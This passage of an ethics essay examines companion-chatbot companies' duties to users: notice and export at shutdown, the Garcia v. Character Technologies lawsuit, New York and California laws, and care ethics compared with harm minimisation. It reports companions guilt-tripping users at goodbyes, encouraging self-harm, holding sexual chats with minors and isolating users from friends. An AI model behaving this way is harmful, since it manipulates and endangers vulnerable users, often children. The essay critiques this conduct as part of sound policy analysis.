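Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that platforms should give users ways to mourn, save their memories and move their characters elsewhere. Her proposals and the cases above suggest that platforms owe users notice, time to say goodbye, export of chats, support, and limits on changing a persona without consent.

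Notice is the easiest obligation to justify, because it usually costs a company little. It is harder to say how much notice is enough. Qwen's users got no grace period, Character.AI's teenagers got four weeks and Doubao's users got three months, but nobody has compared how these groups fared. Companies should give notice to free users as well as paying ones.

Giving users time to say goodbye carries its own risk, because several companion apps already respond to ordinary goodbyes by pleading or trying to make the user feel guilty, as De Freitas and colleagues found in their audit. If a chatbot spent its last two weeks sending messages begging a user not to let it die, that would be worse than a sudden closure. The company should therefore announce the ending in its own name, check what its characters say about it, and not use the last weeks to sell upgrades.

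Exporting chats preserves a record of the relationship but not the relationship itself. Doubao's users doubted that their characters would survive the move to Maoxiang, because the two apps' servers are not connected. Chen Yu thinks users most want to keep the sense that someone remembers and understands them. A file of old messages cannot provide that, but like old letters, it is still worth having.

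Support matters most for a small number of people. Pasandi and Pasandi cite a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Those students may have been mistaken about the cause, but a company that hears such reports cannot assume that shutting the chatbot down is harmless. It should at least direct users to human help beforehand, and it could contact those it has already identified as at risk. Character.AI had risk scores for some of its users, and these scores should help those users at least as much as they help a buyer.

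The duty not to change a persona without consent needs an exception for safety. If a character encourages self-harm, the company should fix it that day without asking users first. Few changes are that urgent. When a company wants to make a companion less flirtatious or replace the underlying model, it could let existing adult users keep the old version for a while, or at least let them try the new one before the switch.

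Pasandi and Pasandi's Relate framework, published in March 2026, offers a more formal way to decide how much a company owes. It sorts AI systems into four tiers by the relationship they create, and obligations grow with each tier. Tools such as calculators are at the bottom, followed by systems that adapt to their users, such as recommendation algorithms. The third tier contains systems that create emotional bonds, for example by remembering a user and mirroring their feelings. Products designed as companions, including Replika and Character.AI, are at the top. Pasandi and Pasandi also propose relational impact assessments, which would examine the attachments a design is likely to produce. If Luka had carried out one before its update, it would have had to ask what erotic role-play meant to the users who paid for it.

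The tiers are useful, but Pasandi and Pasandi describe the obligation at the top tier as "graduated moral consideration" for the AI, while their main reason for it is the company's power over an attached user. That reason supports duties to the user but gives the chatbot no claim of its own. The difference matters when a user wants to delete a companion. If the company's duties are all owed to her, it should let her, but if the companion has some moral standing, its interests also count. The five duties above don't depend on this question, since each can be justified by what the user stands to lose.

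### When continuity does harm

A critic could object that this consideration keeps people attached to something bad for them. Sixth Tone describes a woman surnamed Chen who modeled a Doubao character on her ex-boyfriend, uploaded recordings of his voice and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. The article calls her use an addiction and reports that it made her cling to the past. She might have been better off if Doubao had closed the character months earlier.

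But when the shutdown came, she moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for another copy of her ex on a different platform. Her case shows that closing a companion does not necessarily end the dependence, especially when a rival app sells a replacement, though one case cannot show that sudden endings fail in general. ParentsTogether, an advocacy group that calls chatbot platforms addictive by design, suggests that parents move the app off a child's home screen, block it at certain hours or delete it. It also advises them to help the child reconnect with friends and, if the child is lonely, to treat loneliness as the real issue. This advice is compatible with care ethics and does not require anyone to keep the chatbot running indefinitely.

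The objection is stronger where children are in danger. If a company learns that its characters are having sexual conversations with 13-year-olds, four weeks' notice means four more weeks of those conversations. The company should stop the conversations at once and accept that some children will be upset. It can still explain what it has done, let the children save harmless stories and offer them someone to talk to. Character.AI's two-hour limit is harder to judge. It eased the ending for teenagers who were using the app safely, but it let others keep having chats that the company had decided they should not have, for up to two hours a day.

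Protecting children quickly is also of limited value if the protection does not last. Character.AI's restrictions on minors were voluntary, and when the company went bankrupt, the states warned that a new owner could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). According to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026), the company's standard sale contract omitted all nine conditions the states had set.

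A failing company also has little money to spend on former users, and its creditors want what is left. Companies should therefore plan for a product's end when they launch it. A company could write the privacy terms for any future sale into its contract with users, build the export tool and set aside enough money to run the service for a few months after announcing its closure. A company that cannot afford these measures should reconsider encouraging people to fall in love with its product.

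## Does a duty of care require more than preventing harm?

A company can meet its legal duty of care while ignoring most of what its users need. Few users could sue a company for denying them a proper goodbye, for example. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida had to decide whether Character.AI owed its users even this narrow legal duty.

### The lawsuits against Character.AI

Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer III's mother, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Google had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders that August. According to Tech Policy Press's case tracker, Garcia's claims included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and strict product liability. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless.

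Garcia alleged that Sewell became addicted to the app within a couple of months of downloading it in April 2023. He spent more time alone in his bedroom and left his school basketball team. One character asked him to stay faithful to it and ignore other women's romantic interest. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media.

Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024, alleging that the app had drawn a girl into sexualised conversations from the age of nine. They also alleged that chatbots had encouraged an autistic teenager to harm himself, and that one had suggested it would be understandable if he killed his parents for limiting his screen time. Both suits alleged relational harm as well as physical danger, since the families said the chatbots had come between children and other people.

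In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let all but one of Garcia's claims go forward. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the company had directed its conduct at Sewell and not at Garcia, his mother. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway made no finding about what had happened.

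Character.AI argued that product liability did not apply to its app because the app was a service. Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, even when a plaintiff blamed a violent video game for a stabbing. Conway separated the app's design from what the characters said, and treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, such as its characters' human mannerisms or its failure to check users' ages.

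The company also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output. Conway agreed that it could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, called this decision a mistake.

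Conway's ruling on the duty of care bears most directly on care ethics. The defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell. Under Florida law, a hospital that takes custody of a patient can acquire a duty to prevent that patient's suicide. Garcia conceded that Character.AI never had physical custody of her son, but argued that its control over the app was enough. Conway noted that Garcia cited no authority for this. She instead found a duty on the ground that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others, and can control it, must take precautions.

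On Conway's reasoning, the company owed Sewell the same kind of duty a ladder maker owes its customers, and that duty did not depend on his having confided in the app for months. Garcia's argument about the relationship failed, but care ethicists start from relationships. They think another person's dependence on you is itself a reason to respond, so a responsibility to care can exist even when nobody is in danger. This difference matters more for a user who is lonely but safe than in a case like Sewell's. A company can foresee that some users will become dangerously attached, but negligence law offers no remedy without an injury.

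After the ruling, Character.AI said the court was not yet ready to decide all of its arguments, according to Futurism. The company also said, "We care deeply about the safety of our users", in a statement quoted by the Free Speech Center. Horwitz (2026) reported for Reuters that Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia in January 2026. Neither the settlement nor the dismissals of October 2026 decided whether the companies were liable.

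Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026 and filed an unredacted complaint in October. The state alleges that in 2025 the company's chatbots insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance, encouraged disordered eating, and urged on another user who was thinking about self-harm. It also cites a March 2025 email in which a user told the company's help centre that a chatbot had mocked them and encouraged suicide. Horwitz notes that the circumstances of these chats are unclear. Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters, but has said it prioritises users' safety.

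The company has since restricted minors' chats and added crisis tools. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour in October 2026 and could not. One reporter's test is weak evidence of what the chatbots did in 2025.

### Is a chatbot like a novel?

Character.AI's lawyers compared its characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games, which US courts protect as speech. Judge Conway wanted to know how the two were alike, but the lawyers said little about it. Voinea, Register and colleagues develop the comparison more fully in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), although they use it to argue that companies are responsible.

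They borrow the philosopher Kendall Walton's idea that fiction works like a children's game of make-believe. A child playing doctor uses a cup as a stethoscope without believing it is one. A chatbot's text is also a prop, and its user can play along and have strong feelings without being deluded. One woman they quote compared her chatbot boyfriend to a romance novel.

Voinea and colleagues argue that a chatbot company is more responsible for harm to its users than a novelist is for harm to readers, because the company can monitor conversations as they happen and alter the product at any time. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, people reported more suicides among young men, but few would hold Goethe responsible. He could not tell how a particular reader would take the book or change the copies he had sold.

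They also think companies deliberately make the fiction "leaky". A companion's messages look like texts from a friend, and it can discuss the user's actual day. Character.AI displays a notice that everything its characters say is made up, but a character that says it misses you every morning makes the notice less convincing. In *Move fast and break people?*, Bakir and McStay (2025) also identify difficulty separating role-play from real life as a risk, drawing partly on Garcia's lawsuit.

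The argument is convincing about who is responsible, but if monitoring makes a company responsible, a company might be better off not monitoring. Voinea and colleagues reply that a prudent company could foresee some dangers from the design alone. Their standard is close to Conway's, since both depend on what the company could foresee and control. A care ethicist would add that a companion chatbot offers to listen to its users' troubles, which Goethe never did for his readers.

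### How far can harm minimisation go?

Comparing care ethics with a company that only blocks banned words would be unfair. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how much more a focus on harm can cover. The researchers, a different team from the one that surveyed Character.AI users, collected 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 Replika users had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023.

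The researchers first looked for the outcomes listed in earlier studies of AI harm, such as financial loss. This list missed much of what went wrong between users and their Replikas, so they wrote a new one based on the chatbot's behaviour and on research into human relationships. Harassment and violence made up 34.3% of the harmful instances they found. "Relational transgression", which includes disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity, was second at 25.9%.

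Disregard was the most common of these four. In one example, a user said their daughter had been bullied, and Replika remarked that it was Monday and time to go back to work. Amy, the girl in Gilligan's interviews, would recognise this as a failure to respond. Someone who is careful to minimise harm can therefore object to some failures of care.

The percentages do not measure how often Replika misbehaved in ordinary use, because people post conversations that are funny or shocking, and some users had given their Replika a virtual weapon to see what it would do. Zhang and colleagues classified 29.3% of all the excerpts as harmful, mostly with the help of GPT-4o. They classified 22.7% as harmful in a random sample of 2,000 that they coded by hand, so GPT-4o probably flagged too many. The software is also old. The list of behaviours is more useful than the percentages, because a company can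 test a new model for each behaviour.

Two American states have turned parts of this approach into law. Under New York's AI companion law, which took effect in November 2025, a company must make reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and must refer that user to a crisis service. It must also tell every user that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours if it continues. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

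California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to do the following:

- disclose that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
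- take reasonable measures to stop companions from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct
- report each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals they made

Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This gives Californians a list of specific duties that a court can check, which Garcia had to argue for. Neither law addresses a companion that discourages its user from seeing friends.

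### A teenager who stops seeing his friends

Suppose Callum, who is 15, told a companion app that he was 18. He spends nearly four hours most evenings talking to one character. He has stopped playing football and answering his friends' messages. He has never mentioned self-harm, and his school marks are fine. When he tells the character about a friend's birthday party, it replies that it would rather have him to itself.

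A good harm minimiser would object to the reply at once. Zhang and colleagues would probably classify it as control. Knox and colleagues give nearly the same example, a jealous companion that isolates its user when a better-designed one would not. A care ethicist would agree with the harm minimiser that the company should retrain the model and find out how old Callum is.

Now suppose the character never says anything possessive. Callum fell out with his friends in September, and the app is the most pleasant part of his day. A harm minimiser has to ask whether he is worse off than he would be without the app, or with a better one. Nobody knows, because the app may be keeping him from making up with his friends, or it may be the only thing cheering him up. A care ethicist can respond without settling this, because Callum needs help with his friends whoever caused the problem.

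The usual safety measures would do little for him. The table below judges three of them by Tronto's four virtues.

| Measure | Who notices? | Who answers? | Is the help competent? | Did it reach Callum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age check | Software that estimates his age | The company, by restricting his account | It protects him from sexual content but does not help with his friends | Nobody asks what he did next |
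| Crisis referral | Software that looks for suicidal thoughts or self-harm | A crisis service, if he contacts it | It suits an emergency, which he is not in | The company can count referrals but may not know whether he got help |
| Break reminder | A timer | Nobody | It may get him to bed | The company can see that he logged off, but not why |

Age checks also miss people whose problems are unrelated to age. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, describe "emergent vulnerabilities", which develop as someone uses a companion and which a company cannot fully specify in advance. A widower who passes an age check might be fine when he signs up but depend on the app a year later.

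A crisis referral can save a life, so both approaches should require it. But how the chatbot makes the referral also matters. An essay on the technology site Stuff argues that a chatbot acting as a friend fails its user if it insists on changing the subject when the user reports depression. A companion that has encouraged a user to confide in it for months should not respond to the user's most serious disclosure with a phone number and then return to small talk.

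For Callum, the character could ask about the friends he used to mention and help him write to one of them. It could encourage him to talk to an adult he trusts, and ask a week later how that went. This might not work, and a company should test it before offering it to thousands of teenagers, but it would at least address his problem. If Garcia's account is right, the adults trying to help Sewell did not know about the conversations that mattered most, while the company had a record of them.

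### Objections to care ethics

Tronto's questions can be made more specific, which partly answers the objection that "meet people's needs" is too vague to guide anyone. An engineer can't make a company attentive by building a feature, the way they can build a reminder that appears every three hours, but the company can show who reads complaints about its chatbots and what happened after the last hundred. Whether the user who wrote to Character.AI's help centre in March 2025 got a useful answer is also a matter of fact. It is harder to say how much help is enough, although the role a company advertises sets a rough limit.

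Courts need something more precise than a rough limit. Conway could ask whether the defendants had created a foreseeable risk and could control it. Judges have no comparable test for whether a company has cared enough about Callum's friendships, and without a requirement of injury, millions of lonely users might have a claim. A defender of care ethics could answer that "reasonable care" is vague too, and that judges have made it clearer case by case. But in those cases somebody had been hurt, which gave the judges something definite to examine.

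This objection is a sound argument against making the whole responsibility to care enforceable in court, but lawmakers can still use care ethics to choose specific duties. For example, California already requires companies to report how many referrals they make. It could also require them to study how many users found the referrals helpful.

A company that thinks it knows what users need may become paternalistic and start managing their lives. Teo and colleagues identify a tension between autonomy and paternalism in technical measures that protect users, and they note that seeking connection through a companion can itself be an exercise of autonomy. Noddings's warning against projecting needs onto people is already a reason to leave Ruth's nightly chats alone. For users who want to change their habits, Knox and colleagues usefully distinguish serving a person's immediate desire from serving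 their wish to change it. Their example is giving a cigarette to someone who wants to stop smoking. Helping a teenager use the app less is not paternalistic if he has said he wants to.

Surveillance is the hardest objection to answer. A company can notice that Callum has stopped mentioning his friends only by analysing his private conversations and storing what it finds. Character.AI's bankruptcy showed where such records can end up. Harm minimisers face the same problem, since Voinea and colleagues recommend real-time monitoring and New York requires companies to look for suicidal thoughts. But care ethics gives a company reason to look for much more, including ordinary loneliness. The company could intrude less by having the character ask Callum directly, keeping his answer on his phone and deleting it later. It would then notice less, and some users who needed help would not get it.

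Manzini, Keeling and colleagues avoid some of these problems in *The Code That Binds Us* (2024) by arguing that an appropriate relationship with an AI assistant should respect benefit, human flourishing and autonomy as well as care. Most of them worked at Google, and they write about AI assistants in general. They say care requires the developer to be attentive, responsible and responsive to the user's particular needs. These are three of Tronto's four virtues. The paper omits the fourth, competence, although it does discuss the danger of bad advice.

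They recommend that developers not deliberately design assistants to create emotional dependence, and that they explore ways to test for it. They suggest therapists as a model, because therapists combine friendliness with emotional distance. Companies that make companion apps would find this model difficult to follow because they sell closeness.

Their list helps with paternalism, because autonomy gives Ruth a reason to refuse help that might be pressed on her if care were the only value. It gives no guidance for when the values conflict. If Callum asks the company not to mention his friends again, care and autonomy conflict, and his age is a reason to give care more weight. Someone still has to judge which should prevail. Care ethicists would say that any decision about a particular person requires such judgement, but a company with 20 million accounts will not find that reassuring.

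### Where the approaches require different actions

A harm minimiser and a care ethicist would both forbid a character from encouraging self-harm, having sexual conversations with a child or pressing a user to drop their friends. Both would also require crisis referrals, but they disagree about what the company should do after making one. A harm minimiser would use good statistics to study whether referrals reduce self-harm across all users, and would improve the wording if they did not. A care ethicist would also want somebody to find out whether each referred user got help, which would require a follow-up message and perhaps a trained person to read the reply.

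A harm minimiser and a care ethicist can also disagree about design. Voinea and colleagues suggest that companies remove some human-like traits, such as first-person language, and limit the chatbot's memory to reduce attachment. This would probably protect some users, but Teo and colleagues observe that both the benefits and the harms may grow as a chatbot becomes more human-like. A harm minimiser could accept a duller companion for everyone if it prevented enough serious injuries. A care ethicist would be more reluctant to remove a feature that some people rely on, and would first look for a way to protect those in danger without changing everyone's companion.

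A company with too few safety staff can justify putting users who may hurt themselves ahead of Callum's football, but having a character ask about his friends takes very little work. If the company declines because he might then spend less time on the app, it cannot use the staff shortage as an excuse.
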